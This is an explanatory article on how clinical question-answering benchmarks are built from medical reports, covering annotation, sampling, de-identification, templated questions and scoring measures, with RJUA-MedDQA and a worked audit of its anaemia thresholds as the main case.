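# Building expert-annotated clinical question-answering benchmarks from medical reports

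## What an expert-annotated clinical benchmark contains

A clinical question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions and answers about patients' medical reports. Developers give the reports and questions to an AI system, compare its answers with those in the benchmark, and publish a score. In an expert-annotated benchmark, clinicians read the reports to provide the answers. The reports range from a one-page laboratory sheet to a long discharge summary. A question can be as simple as "What is the patient's haemoglobin?" or as demanding as "What stage is this cancer?"

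An annotator reads a report and records an answer, called the reference label. This label is an estimate of the truth, and when it is wrong, a system that answers correctly is marked wrong. In careful projects, two annotators read the same report independently, and their agreement is how often they record the same answer. When they differ, an adjudicator, usually a more senior specialist, decides which label to keep.

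### The parts of an item

An item is one question with everything needed to answer and score it. Suppose an ultrasound report on a 58-year-old man describes a 5.2 cm left kidney cyst that does not press on the renal pelvis, the funnel where urine collects. The report also gives last year's measurement, 4.4 cm. The question is "What treatment is advisable?"

The report doesn't contain the answer, so the item may include a context, a short passage of medical knowledge that links findings to a conclusion. *RJUA-MedDQA* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes one on kidney cysts. Under its rules, doctors monitor cysts smaller than 3.5 cm that cause no symptoms, consider draining cysts of 4 to 8 cm through a needle, and operate on cysts that exceed 8 cm or press on the renal pelvis. For the man in the example, the reference label would be "consider needle drainage".

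The answer to even this small item is debatable. According to the same passage, most kidney cysts are benign and not all need treatment, so a urologist who knew that the man had no pain might well keep monitoring the cyst. The passage also gives no rule for a 3.8 cm cyst.

### Questions with and without a context

RJUA-MedDQA is a urology benchmark from Renji Hospital in Shanghai and the technology company Ant Group. It holds 2,000 images of Chinese medical reports, nearly half of them photographs that patients took, and 72,164 questions. Jin and colleagues set two tasks, which they write as functions. The simpler one is

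F(D, Q) = a

where D is the report, Q the question, a the answer and F the AI system. The system has to find the answer in the image or work it out from the figures printed there. This tests reading, which is harder than it sounds: the photographs can be skewed or blurred, tables come with and without lines, and one hospital's "impression" is another's "conclusion". The other task adds a context, C:

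F(D, C, Q) = a

Here C contains the passages needed for the answer mixed with irrelevant ones, called distractors. The system must pick out the relevant passage, locate the matching findings in the report, and apply the passage to them. The questions concern the diagnosis, the status of the disease (the stage of a prostate cancer, for example) or the advice to give. Some are multiple-choice and others require a short written answer.

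A high score on the second task is weak evidence that a system can apply the medical knowledge it receives. Jin and colleagues ran GPT-4, then a leading language model, on text versions of the reports, with and without the contexts that supply this knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, the contexts raised its accuracy from 0.70 to 0.86 for laboratory reports, but only from 0.62 to 0.66 for scan, pathology and similar reports. So GPT-4 could answer most of these questions using medical knowledge from its training, or by ruling out options. Newer models have more medical knowledge, so the contexts probably help them even less.

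### Copied, calculated and inferred answers

Whether an item needs a specialist depends on whether the annotator copies the answer from the report, calculates it from figures in the report, or infers it with medical knowledge. The kidney-cyst report allows all three. Adding up the question counts that Jin and colleagues published by these three methods gives a rough idea of the proportions in a real benchmark.

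| Answer | Example from the cyst report | What the annotator needs | Questions in RJUA-MedDQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copied | How large is the cyst? 5.2 cm | Careful reading | 58,268 (81%) |
| Calculated | How much has it grown? 0.8 cm | Arithmetic, or comparison with a printed normal range | 11,822 (16%) |
| Inferred | What treatment is advisable? Consider needle drainage | Medical knowledge | 2,074 (3%) |

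Only the inferred answers need a specialist, and the project assigned its annotators accordingly. Ten annotators with basic medical knowledge recorded the contents of the reports and marked which results were abnormal. Five urologists handled diagnosis, status and advice. The total of 72,000 questions is therefore a poor measure of how much specialist judgement the benchmark contains. The true share of inferred answers is somewhat below 3%, because some reports state the diagnosis outright and the urologists only had to recognise it.

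A benchmark needs almost no clinicians if its answers can all be copied or calculated from the report. *MedRepBench* (Shang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,925 Chinese report images collected at the internet company Baidu, and it deliberately leaves out diagnosis and treatment. The fields for each laboratory test are the name, value, unit, normal range and a flag for abnormal results. Text-recognition software read the images, and a language model sorted the text into those fields. Human annotators then audited 200 reports and agreed with more than 97% of the fields. The remaining errors were mostly misaligned tables and misread handwriting, which a careful person without clinical training could correct.

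The line between calculating and inferring is less clear than it looks in the table. *Annotating Electronic Medical Records for Question Answering* (Raghavan, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2018) separates inferences that take ordinary logic from those that take medical training. Ordinary logic is enough to conclude that thyroid surgery did not cause a patient's hoarseness if the patient was already hoarse before it. But to learn from the entry "G8P3325" that a patient has been pregnant, the reader must know obstetric shorthand. The guidelines also let annotators conclude from a prescription for metformin that a patient has diabetes. That is usually right, but doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, so the label would be false for some patients. An annotator who did not know the drug's other uses would miss the error, however carefully they read.

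### Why the answer already in the record is not enough

Hospital records already contain diagnoses and stages entered by doctors who saw the patient. Copying these into a benchmark would cost far less than paying specialists to reread the records. For *CancerGUIDE* (2025), a benchmark of cancer treatment decisions, 13 oncologists spent an average of 46.5 minutes on each of 121 patient notes, or nearly $390 a note at the stated rate of $500 an hour.

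Often, however, there is nothing to copy. Doctors stage most cancers with the TNM system, which grades the extent of the primary tumour (T), its spread to nearby lymph nodes (N) and distant metastasis (M). *Expanding the Secondary Use of Prostate Cancer Real World Data* (Bozkurt, Magnani and colleagues, 2022) searched an American academic hospital's structured fields and two cancer registries for the stage of 5,461 prostate cancer patients, and found no clinical stage for about a third of them. *Availability of Stage Information From Cancer Registries* (Bosetti, Visser and colleagues, 2026) found a complete TNM stage for 60% of prostate cancers diagnosed in 2017–19 across the European countries it studied, with more than 90% in the Netherlands and 7% in Italy. The gaps in registry data overstate how often doctors left the stage out, because they partly reflect what registries collect, and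 some registries use other staging systems.

Single reports are closer to what a benchmark contains, and they give the stage even less often. *Towards More Structure* compared written PET/CT reports for 395 lung cancer patients with detailed markings of the tumours on the images. Only 6% of the written reports gave an explicit stage, and 22% lacked the information to work out at least one of T, N and M. For the large group in between, a specialist could derive the stage from the description, which is the work a benchmark needs expert annotators to do.

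A recorded answer can also be wrong. Bozkurt and colleagues had a nurse and a clinical fellow review patients' charts afresh, then compared their findings with the stored data using kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance). Kappa was 0.98 for the pathological stage, which comes from tissue removed at surgery, but 0.64 for the clinical T category, which doctors assign from examination and imaging. A main cause was that the pathological stage had been entered in the field for the clinical one. The two readers agreed better with each other on clinical staging, at 0.85, which suggests that a fresh reading is more repeatable than the database, though both readers could make the same mistake.

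Other recorded diagnoses are only provisional. *Diagnostic error increases mortality and length of hospital stay* compared the admission and discharge diagnoses of 755 patients who entered a university-affiliated hospital through the emergency room, and found that they differed substantially in 12.3% of cases. Many laboratory and scan reports include a provisional diagnosis under a heading such as "clinical diagnosis", giving the condition the doctor suspected when ordering the test. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-4V and a model from the Qwen family sometimes gave this diagnosis as the conclusion of the whole report. If annotators had copied it into the reference labels, the benchmark would have scored this mistake as correct.

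Facts from outside the report also shape what a doctor writes in it. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of labels for the same 500 chest X-ray studies. Five radiologists had labelled the images, with the majority deciding, and another radiologist had labelled only the written summaries. Average kappa between the two sets was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how findings marked "uncertain" were treated. That is low for trained radiologists, but part of the gap comes from the instructions. The radiologist reading the summaries was to mark only the most specific condition, while those reading the images marked every condition they saw. Other disagreements had a clinical cause. A phrase such as "decreased pulmonary edema" makes sense only beside an earlier scan, which the radiologist writing the report had and those labelling the images lacked. Reports can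 also omit findings that are visible in the image. In intensive care, for example, radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed.

This can make a benchmark unfair as well as inaccurate. If the reference label depends on last month's scan but the AI system receives only today's report, the system can interpret the report perfectly and still fail the item. Annotators who work from the same report at least have the same information as the system.

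### From medical students to whole patient records

Early medical question-answering systems mostly drew on research literature and textbooks rather than individual patients' records. An IBM project, described by Raghavan and colleagues in 2018, was among the first to build a sizeable set of questions about such records. Eleven third- and fourth-year medical students, working intermittently over 11 months, wrote 5,696 questions about 71 de-identified patient records from the Cleveland Clinic. While writing, the students saw only a summary screen or one recent note, and imagined that they were preparing for the patient's visit. They didn't see the full record because a student who has just read "the most recent colonoscopy was in 2005" tends to ask a question in the same words, which makes the answer too easy to find. A different student then searched the record for answers, and 1,747 of the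 questions had been answered by the time of publication.

Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, rose over four pilot rounds from 0.36 to 0.54, 0.63 and finally 0.71. In each round, two students answered about 40 questions on each of three records. Some early disagreements were oversights, which became rarer once the students read every note in order instead of searching. Others arose because the students applied different standards of evidence. Given two high blood-pressure readings taken weeks apart, one student recorded hypertension because the readings met the criteria, while another accepted only a diagnosis that a doctor had written down. Written rules settled such cases. After the final round, the team switched to one annotator per record, so the kappa of 0.71 reflects agreement in a small pilot, not in the finished dataset. It also measures whether two students pointed to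 the same note, which is a weaker test than whether they gave the same final answer.

Writing questions by hand was slow, so other groups looked for faster methods. *Biomedical Question Answering*, a survey by Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2021), describes emrQA, a much larger dataset built by filling in the blanks in question templates with existing annotations of clinical notes. A later analysis found that emrQA's answers were usually incomplete and that a reader could often answer its questions without medical knowledge. Expert-annotated datasets avoided some of these problems but, according to the survey, held only hundreds to a few thousand items because of their cost.

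RJUA-QA (Lyu, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a consultation dataset from Renji Hospital and Ant Group, contains 2,132 questions from virtual patients modelled on real urology cases. A language model drafted the questions and answers, the team matched each to passages from guidelines and textbooks, and clinicians checked the result. In one item, a 71-year-old man says he gets up three to five times a night and his urine stream has grown thin. The labelled diagnosis is an enlarged prostate, and the labelled advice is a PSA blood test and an ultrasound scan. Here the question states the symptoms, but a year later the two institutions built RJUA-MedDQA from images of reports, where the system must first find the relevant facts on the page.

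In 2025 and 2026, benchmarks expanded to longer documents and whole patient records, and their papers reported more about how closely the human readers agreed. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) covers 134 hospital cases and reports how many labels each successive reviewer left unchanged. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), two oncologists separately read each patient's complete file, and the paper reports kappa for both easy and hard questions. The newest of these benchmarks, *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026), was released in September and covers patients with a median of 400 notes each. A language model wrote its questions and answers, and two physicians checked each pair.

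## Choosing the reports, the questions and the form of the answers

### Sampling the reports

Jin and colleagues drew the reports for RJUA-MedDQA from the database of Renji Hospital's urology department. Of the 2,000 images, 402 are screenshots, 619 are scanned PDFs and 979 are photographs that patients took. The team compared the sample with the department's workload for 2023, which came to 934,675 laboratory tests and 401,615 scans, pathology examinations and similar procedures. The sample includes 48 of the 50 commonest laboratory tests and 18 of the 20 commonest other examinations. (The paper gives the latter as 98%, but 18 out of 20 is 90%.)

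This kind of coverage requires only one report per test, so it doesn't show whether common and rare conditions appear in realistic proportions. For their earlier consultation dataset, Lyu and colleagues set the share of each disease by hand, guided partly by how often it occurs. An enlarged prostate accounts for 24% of that dataset and a kidney abscess for 0.6%, or about 13 items. These proportions are realistic, but 13 items are too few to measure how well a system handles kidney abscesses. For their myeloma benchmark, Moll and colleagues grouped patients by the number of reports in their files and by how recent the last entry was, then drew 100 patients from across the groups so that both short and long files were represented.

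Another decision is whether to keep poor-quality images. Jin and colleagues kept them in RJUA-MedDQA, and classed 386 photographs as low quality because software found fewer than three corners of the page or measured a skew of more than 15 degrees. Shang and colleagues began with 8,000 randomly chosen reports and kept about a quarter, after dropping near-duplicates, reports without a usable laboratory table, and images that were small, badly blurred or cut off. The choice has a large effect on scores. When GPT-4 answered questions about tables in RJUA-MedDQA from software-extracted text, its accuracy was 0.71 for good photographs and 0.40 for poor ones.

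The main limitation of RJUA-MedDQA's sample is that it comes from one department. The patients were already seeing a urologist, so a raised PSA (a blood marker for prostate cancer) is more likely to mean cancer in them than in people having a routine check-up. Advice that suits them may be too aggressive for other patients. The labels may also reflect one hospital's habits.

*MedQARo* (Rogoz, Ionescu and colleagues, 2025) is a Romanian benchmark built from cancer patients' case summaries. A model trained on breast and lung cancer patients from one Bucharest hospital exactly matched the reference label for 60% of questions about new patients from that hospital, but for only 34% of questions about patients from another centre. The second group had different cancers and a different set of questions, so the change of hospital explains only part of the drop.

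### Removing patients' identities

A project has to remove anything that could identify a patient before it releases its data. Shang and colleagues used software to find and black out names, addresses and identity numbers in their Chinese report images, and people then inspected every image. Rogoz and colleagues removed names, dates of birth and personal identification numbers before annotation began. Both groups then published their data.

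Some projects can't publish their records. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 183 people screened or treated for breast cancer. The data authority replaced the patients' identifiers with study codes and kept the key that links them. Because the key exists, the records are still personal data under European law, and the team could publish only invented examples. Outside specialists therefore can't check the labels against the records.

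The description of RJUA-MedDQA is ambiguous about whether its reports are real. Jin and colleagues call the images real-world reports, but they also write that they processed and anonymised the raw reports to create synthetic data for "virtual patients". The reports are probably real and the identities invented, since so many of the images are patients' own photographs. However, the paper doesn't list what the team changed. Changing a patient's age, unlike changing a name, can alter the meaning of a result, because a PSA level that is unremarkable at 75 may be worrying at 50. If the urologists labelled the altered reports, their labels would still fit those reports, but the reports might describe a combination of findings that no real patient had.

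### Recovering text and tables from images

Text-recognition software returns fragments of text with their positions on the page. If a program simply strings the fragments together, a table of blood results becomes a jumble in which the reader can't tell which number belongs to which test. Jin and colleagues' method, Efficient Structural Restoration Annotation (ESRA), uses the positions to rebuild the layout as plain text:

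1. It sorts the fragments by their position on the page.
2. It puts fragments at roughly the same height on the same line. An adjustable tolerance keeps neighbouring lines apart when the photograph is skewed.
3. It estimates the width of a character. To do this it groups the fragments on a line by height, takes the group with the most characters, and divides that group's total width by its number of characters.
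4. It fills the gap between two neighbouring fragments with spaces. The number of spaces is the gap divided by 0.7 times the character width, with a minimum of one.

Suppose the word "haemoglobin" and its result, "95", are 84 pixels apart, and a character is 12 pixels wide. The method inserts 84 / (0.7 × 12) = 10 spaces, so the result stays in its own column.

The ten annotators with basic medical knowledge then saw the image beside the recovered text. They corrected it and marked up its parts instead of typing everything out. They recorded each fact as a pair, such as "age: 58", and each table row as four fields: the test, the result, the normal range and whether the result was abnormal. If the report gave no range, they marked the result as undetermined.

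With ESRA, the annotators' speed doubled from 5 to 10 images an hour, and their accuracy, checked on 100 images, rose from 70% to 96.8%. These figures cover transcription, not clinical labels. A specialist can still draw the wrong conclusion from a perfectly copied "haemoglobin 95 g/L". The 96.8% presumably counts fields rather than whole images, since a share of 100 images would be a whole percentage. The final error rate may be lower, because the annotators then checked one another's work, and software flagged missing values, tables with the wrong number of rows and doubtful "abnormal" marks.

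### Multiplying questions with templates

Once the contents of a report are in fields, a program can generate questions from templates without anyone making a new judgement. For example, it can insert "haemoglobin" into "Is [test] within the [normal range]?" and take the answer from the "abnormal" field. It can also replace "normal range" with "reference range" or "standard values", using a list of synonyms that urologists helped to compile.

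RJUA-MedDQA has 21,784 questions about single table entries, 10,892 about several entries at once, and 10,892 about whether one result is normal. The first number is exactly twice each of the others, which suggests that the program made four questions from each of 10,892 table rows. These 43,568 questions are 60% of the benchmark. If an annotator misread a row, up to four reference labels could be wrong.

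There are far fewer clinical questions, with 1,228 multiple-choice and 846 short-answer. The two sets overlap because Jin and colleagues assembled the short answers from the correct options of the multiple-choice questions, so the number of separate clinical judgements is probably closer to 1,228 than to the total of 2,074.

Templates also tend to produce questions that have an answer, since the program starts from a filled field, but real users ask about things the report doesn't mention. Jin and colleagues tried 134 such questions on GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that reads images, and it responded incorrectly to 89 of them, often with text that wasn't in the report. A benchmark needs unanswerable questions to detect this fault.

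A benchmark can instead start from questions that people have really asked. *ArchEHR-QA* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026) matches patients' messages from public health forums to real hospital records. In one message, a patient describes a stay in intensive care and asks whether a risky heart procedure was necessary. A clinician rewrote this as "Why was cardiac catheterization recommended to the patient?" and answered it in about 75 words, citing the sentences in the record that support each statement. Such questions are closer to what patients want to know, but each takes so much work that the dataset still has only 167 cases, even after growing since it was first described.

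### Counting judgements rather than questions

MedQARo is much larger than the Finnish breast cancer set, but the difference in expert work is smaller. MedQARo's breast and lung cancer part has 102,646 question-answer pairs from 1,011 patients, and the newest version adds 3,234 pairs from 231 patients with other cancers. The Finnish set has 1,664 pairs from 183 patients.

For MedQARo, two experienced physicians wrote 48 questions about breast cancer and 61 about lung cancer. Five residents (doctors in specialist training) read each patient's case summary once and answered all the relevant questions, and the two physicians reviewed the answers. The program then paired every answer with two wordings of the question, so the number of distinct answers is half the total, or 51,323. Rogoz and colleagues estimate that the whole project took nearly 3,000 hours, or about 3.4 minutes an answer, a small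 fraction of the time that CancerGUIDE's oncologists spent on each note. Most of MedQARo's questions are simpler, such as whether the patient has lung metastases, and the residents agreed closely on them, with an average kappa of 0.96 on 350 pairs that all five answered.

Asking a question in a second wording tests whether a system is sensitive to phrasing, but adds very little information about accuracy. In the Finnish study, the best-scoring model gave the same answer to both wordings 97.3% of the time. Answers about the same patient are also related. If a patient has no metastases, that determines the answers about lung metastases, bone metastases and the number of metastatic sites.

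Statisticians allow for this by estimating an effective number of questions:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of questions, m is the number per patient, and ρ is the correlation between a system's results on two questions about the same patient. MedQARo's main test set has 15,546 question-answer pairs from 153 patients, or about 102 per patient. If ρ were only 0.05, the test set would measure a system's accuracy about as precisely as 2,600 independent questions. For a system that scores 70%, the margin of error would be 1.8 percentage points, instead of the 0.7 calculated from the raw count.

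Asking about the same finding in several ways does little to make the labels more trustworthy. If a resident records the wrong stage, two questions about it produce two wrong labels. A second specialist who reads the summary independently might catch the mistake. With a fixed budget, having experts judge more patients, or judge the same patients twice, is usually better than writing more templates. Moll and colleagues wrote 48 templates of varying difficulty but used only five questions for each of their 100 patients.

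Saukkoriipi and colleagues had one oncologist answer up to 21 questions about each patient, then answer them again two months later without seeing the earlier answers. Of 1,927 answers given in both rounds, 1,685 (87.4%) were identical. The team dropped the other 242, set 21 aside for development and kept 1,664. Dropping the inconsistent answers removed many careless errors, but not mistaken beliefs the oncologist held both times. It also made the test easier, because the questions a specialist answers inconsistently are probably the hard ones. The best model's accuracy of 95.3% would likely have been lower on the full set.

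### How the form of the answer changes the score

Multiple choice is the simplest form to score, but it rewards guessing. RJUA-MedDQA offers four options, so a system that knows 72% of the answers and guesses the rest at random will score 79% on average.

Even this form can be hard to score, because AI systems often write a sentence instead of naming an option. Jin and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference label, but this rule would accept "not prostate cancer" when the label was "prostate cancer". Saukkoriipi and colleagues required the answer to contain the right label and none of the wrong ones. They also needed special handling for labels such as N1 and N1a, two lymph-node categories, because "N1a" contains "N1".

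Exact match is the strictest measure for short answers. It works well for a year or a tumour stage, but it can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. Rogoz and colleagues standardised many of MedQARo's labels as abbreviations, such as "ADK" for adenocarcinoma. A program that always answers "No" matches 18% of the labels in the main test set. Phi-4-mini, a small language model, matched almost none before training on the dataset and 70% afterwards. The untrained model must have been writing its answers in the wrong form to score so far below a constant "No". GPT-5.2, which had no such training either, matched 19% on a sample of 100 questions. Rogoz and colleagues conclude that training on the task matters more than general ability. They may be right, but their scores don't show how much of the improvement came from learning to read case summaries and how much from learning the dataset's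 abbreviations.

Some questions have several correct answers, such as a list of diagnoses or tests. The usual score for a list is F1, which combines precision (the share of the system's entries that are right) with recall (the share of the reference entries that it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference list is "PSA, ultrasound" and the system gives "PSA, ultrasound, urine test". Precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.80. If the system had written "prostate-specific antigen" and the scoring program didn't match this to "PSA", F1 would fall to 0.40. Mismatches like this may explain why GPT-3.5 scored 0.46 on diagnoses but 0.02 on advice in Lyu and colleagues' dataset. All five models they tested scored between 0.02 and 0.05 on advice, and it seems unlikely that models which often found the right disease were almost always wrong about what to do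 next.

*On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) scores ranked lists, such as possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. The average over all questions shows how close to the top a system tends to put the right answer.

For longer text, many benchmarks measure the overlap of words with the reference label. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that series has L words, the system's answer has m and the reference label has n, then precision is L/m, recall is L/n, and the formula for F1 simplifies to

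ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

### Correct advice that scores badly

In the earlier example of the man with the 5.2 cm kidney cyst, the reference label might be "Consider draining the cyst through a needle", which has seven words. The table shows how three possible answers would score.

| Answer | Clinically | Contains the label? | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aspiration of the cyst under ultrasound guidance is reasonable | Correct | No (0) | 0.25 |
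| Do not consider draining the cyst through a needle | Wrong | Yes (1) | 0.88 |
| The label itself, followed by 28 words of sound explanation | Correct | Yes (1) | 0.33 |

The first answer gives the same advice as the label, since aspiration means drawing off fluid through a needle. But the two share only the words "the cyst", so ROUGE-L is 2 × 2 / (9 + 7) = 0.25. The second answer reverses the advice and scores best on both measures. The explanation in the third answer lowers its ROUGE-L score by two-thirds. If the question were multiple choice, any system that picked needle drainage would get full marks, regardless of how it would have worded a written answer.

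This makes the overall results for RJUA-MedDQA hard to compare across columns. In the table below, the first three columns show accuracy, counting an answer as correct if it contains the label, and the last column shows ROUGE-L.

| System (2024) | Table entries | Normal or abnormal | Clinical, multiple choice | Clinical, short answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-VL-Plus, from the image | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
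| GPT-4V, from the image | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Qwen, from ESRA text | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4, from ESRA text | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.29 |

GPT-4 scored 0.79 on the multiple-choice clinical questions and 0.29 on the short answers. For advice based on laboratory reports, the scores were 0.87 and 0.05. The two scales are not comparable, although Jin and colleagues call the short-answer performance "remarkably poor". In *MedCite* (2025), systems that answered medical questions with 83% to 94% accuracy had ROUGE-L scores of only 0.17 to 0.22. A score of 0.29 could therefore mean that most of the answers were correct or that most were wrong.

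The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On table entries, Qwen-VL-Plus had higher accuracy than GPT-4V but a lower ROUGE-L (0.38 against 0.68). Jin and colleagues explain that the Qwen model wrote long sentences, which lowers ROUGE-L, while GPT-4V changed the number of decimal places, so its answers did not match the labels. They judged both models' answers to be generally accurate.

No results for later models on RJUA-MedDQA seem to have appeared, so these scores are not a guide to current systems. Newer work on other medical questions shows that part of the gap between the two forms is real. *From Small to Large* (2026) gave models the same 2,576 questions with and without the answer options, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without them. In *ROUNDS* (2026), accuracy on diagnoses fell from 76.9% to 57.0%. Both studies graded the open answers as right or wrong, so word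 overlap can't explain the drop. Some of it may come from questions that make little sense without their options, such as those asking for the "most likely" of several plausible conditions.

Seeing the possible answers seems to help a system, whether or not it then has to write the answer out. This may explain why the Finnish study's best model scored almost the same when it wrote its answer (95.3%) as when it chose from a list (95.7%), since the prompt showed the possible answers in both cases. The Finnish questions also mostly ask for facts in the record, where options help less than with a diagnosis.

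### Grading free text by meaning

*ReEvalMed* (2025) concludes that ROUGE-L and similar measures don't indicate whether a generated medical report is clinically reliable. A grader has to compare meanings, and needs rules for doing so. Under the instructions in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), correct synonyms and more specific terms are acceptable, but an incomplete answer counts as wrong. In the cyst example, "aspiration" would be marked correct and "treat the cyst" wrong.

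Simple programs apply such rules badly. *ClinicalBench* (2026) compared keyword matching with a physician's judgement on 240 answers, and the two agreed on 54.2% of them. When they disagreed, the program was usually too strict. Most of the disagreements came from faulty reference answers rather than from the keywords, but even where the reference answer was correct, agreement rose only to 64.2%.

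Many projects now use a language model to grade answers. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cases Get Rare*, used GPT-5.2 to judge whether the main procedure in an answer matched the one in the reference answer. Physicians checked 100 of its judgements and agreed with 93%. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a benchmark in Bangla, the model grader scored answers far too high, giving GPT-5-Mini 80.2% when human assessors gave it 57.6%. Lee and colleagues' grader had an easier task because it only had to compare two named procedures. A model grader needs checking on each new benchmark, preferably by the specialists who wrote the labels.

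Such a check should include answers that the grader accepted. In the Finnish study, an oncologist reviewed the 78 answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong and judged 15 of them correct. That would raise the best model's accuracy from 95.3% to 96.2%. Nobody reviewed the other 1,586 answers in the same way, so the review could only raise the accuracy.

One benchmark can use several of these measures. MedDocBench, a set of medical documents described in *Citrus-V* (2025), scores extracted tables by F1 on their fields, simple questions by exact match after standardising the format, and free text with a model grader. For a benchmark like RJUA-MedDQA, a closed list of answers would suit cancer stages because doctors already use fixed codes for them. Treatment advice needs a grader that compares meanings because doctors can phrase it in many ways. Its scores shouldn't be averaged with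 the rest.

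## Building the shared context database

Specialists can avoid differently worded advice by choosing their labels from a shared list. For RJUA-MedDQA, Jin and colleagues built a database of 178 titled contexts, and the urologists labelled a report by attaching titles to it. The team used the same contexts in the test questions, so a mistake in a context can affect both the question and its reference label.

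### Labelling a report with tags

The team set up the database before the clinical labelling began. The contexts come mainly from the 2022 edition of the Chinese guidelines for urological and andrological diseases and from clinical experience. The urologists then added to it as they worked. For the man with the 5.2 cm kidney cyst, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. A urologist reads the ultrasound report and records the diagnosis, a kidney cyst, which the report states in its conclusion.
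2. The urologist searches the database titles for "cyst" and finds an entry called "Renal Cysts Treatment".
3. If the entry fits the report, the urologist attaches its title or number as a tag.
4. If no entry fits, the urologist writes a new context, gives it a descriptive title and attaches that. The next urologist to see a similar report can reuse it.

Each report can have three kinds of tag: diagnosis, stage or status, and advice, which includes treatment and further tests. A report can have several diagnoses or none. The urologists left out findings that were only suspected.

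With tags, two urologists record the same procedure the same way, even if one calls it "aspiration" and the other "needle drainage". Jin and colleagues say that tagging made the work faster and more consistent, but they give no measurements of either.

A tag can also be too coarse. "Renal Cysts Treatment" covers monitoring, drainage and surgery, so the tag alone doesn't show which one the patient needs. Jin and colleagues don't explain how the urologists recorded that choice. CancerGUIDE's tags are finer because its oncologists used the numbers of individual steps in a treatment guideline.

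Editing existing entries is another risk in a database that grows during labelling. If a urologist tags 40 reports with an entry and a colleague then changes a threshold in it, the 40 labels now imply judgements that nobody made about those patients. It's safer to save the new version under a new number and recheck the 40 reports.

### Seven types of context

Jin and colleagues sorted the contexts into seven types, meant to follow how a doctor reads a report. They name the types without defining them, so the descriptions below rely on the names and the published examples. "Other reports" are scans, pathology reports and similar documents.

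| Type | What it covers | Laboratory reports | Other reports | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examination-Disease | The disease that a result points to | 55 | 3 | 58 |
| Examination-Status | The severity that a result points to | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Disease-Status | The stage or outlook of a disease | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Disease-Advice | What to do next about a disease | 46 | 0 | 46 |
| Examination | An examination in itself | 0 | 7 | 7 |
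| Disease-Examination | Further tests for a disease | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Disease-Treatment | How to treat a disease | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | | 109 | 69 | 178 |

The number of contexts for each kind of report largely reflects what the reports leave out. Laboratory reports give numbers and rarely name a disease, so the urologists needed 55 contexts to get from results to diagnoses. Scan and pathology reports usually end with a conclusion, so three contexts were enough, even though these reports cover some 334 diseases and diagnoses.

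The context types overlap. Jin and colleagues say they wrote no treatment contexts for laboratory reports, because a single laboratory sheet is a poor basis for a treatment plan. But a laboratory entry on thrombosis, filed under Disease-Advice, recommends low-molecular-weight heparin, which is a treatment.

The whole database is short. Multiplying the number of contexts in each group by their average length gives about 23,200 characters, and the 40 treatment contexts make up more than half of that. (The paper gives an overall average of 135.1 per context, but this is the plain mean of the nine group averages. The true average is about 130.5.)

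There are 1,228 multiple-choice clinical questions and 178 contexts, or about seven questions per context. The questions must be spread unevenly, since some reports state the answer outright and some conditions are much more common than others. An error in the anaemia context could spoil dozens of questions. Only three contexts cover disease status in scan and pathology reports. There may have been only a dozen questions on disease status, because the seven systems' multiple-choice scores on them were 0, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.50, all multiples of one-twelfth.

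### A worked audit: "Mild Anemia"

The paper prints five entries in English translation. The one titled "Mild Anemia" classifies haemoglobin of 90 to 120 g/L as mild anaemia and 60 to 90 g/L as moderate anaemia, so a value of exactly 90 g/L fits both. The entry has no rule for severe anaemia and gives the same ranges for men and women.

The thresholds seem to follow a Chinese convention. The criteria quoted in *A Risk Warning Model for Anemia* define anaemia as haemoglobin of 120 g/L or below in men and 110 g/L or below in non-pregnant women. It is mild down to 90, moderate from 60 to 89 and severe from 30 to 59. WHO's *Guideline on haemoglobin cutoffs to define anaemia in individuals and populations* (2024) sets higher limits. For adults, mild anaemia is 110–129 g/L in men and 110–119 in non-pregnant women, moderate anaemia is 80–109 in both, and severe anaemia is below 80. The table applies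 all three to the same results.

| Haemoglobin (g/L) | RJUA-MedDQA entry | Chinese criteria | WHO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125 | No anaemia (implied) | No anaemia | Mild in men, none in women |
| 115 | Mild | Mild in men, none in women | Mild |
| 95 | Mild | Mild | Moderate |
| 90 | Mild and moderate | Mild | Moderate |
| 75 | Moderate | Moderate | Severe |
| 55 | No rule | Severe | Severe |

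The overlap at 90 is plainly a mistake, but 95 can be either "mild" or "moderate" because the two conventions draw the line in different places. WHO kept its own severity bands because there was too little evidence to change them. The threshold for anaemia itself is also partly a matter of choice. WHO sets it at the 5th percentile of healthy people, so about one healthy person in twenty falls below it. A benchmark can reasonably use either convention, but the context should name the one it uses.

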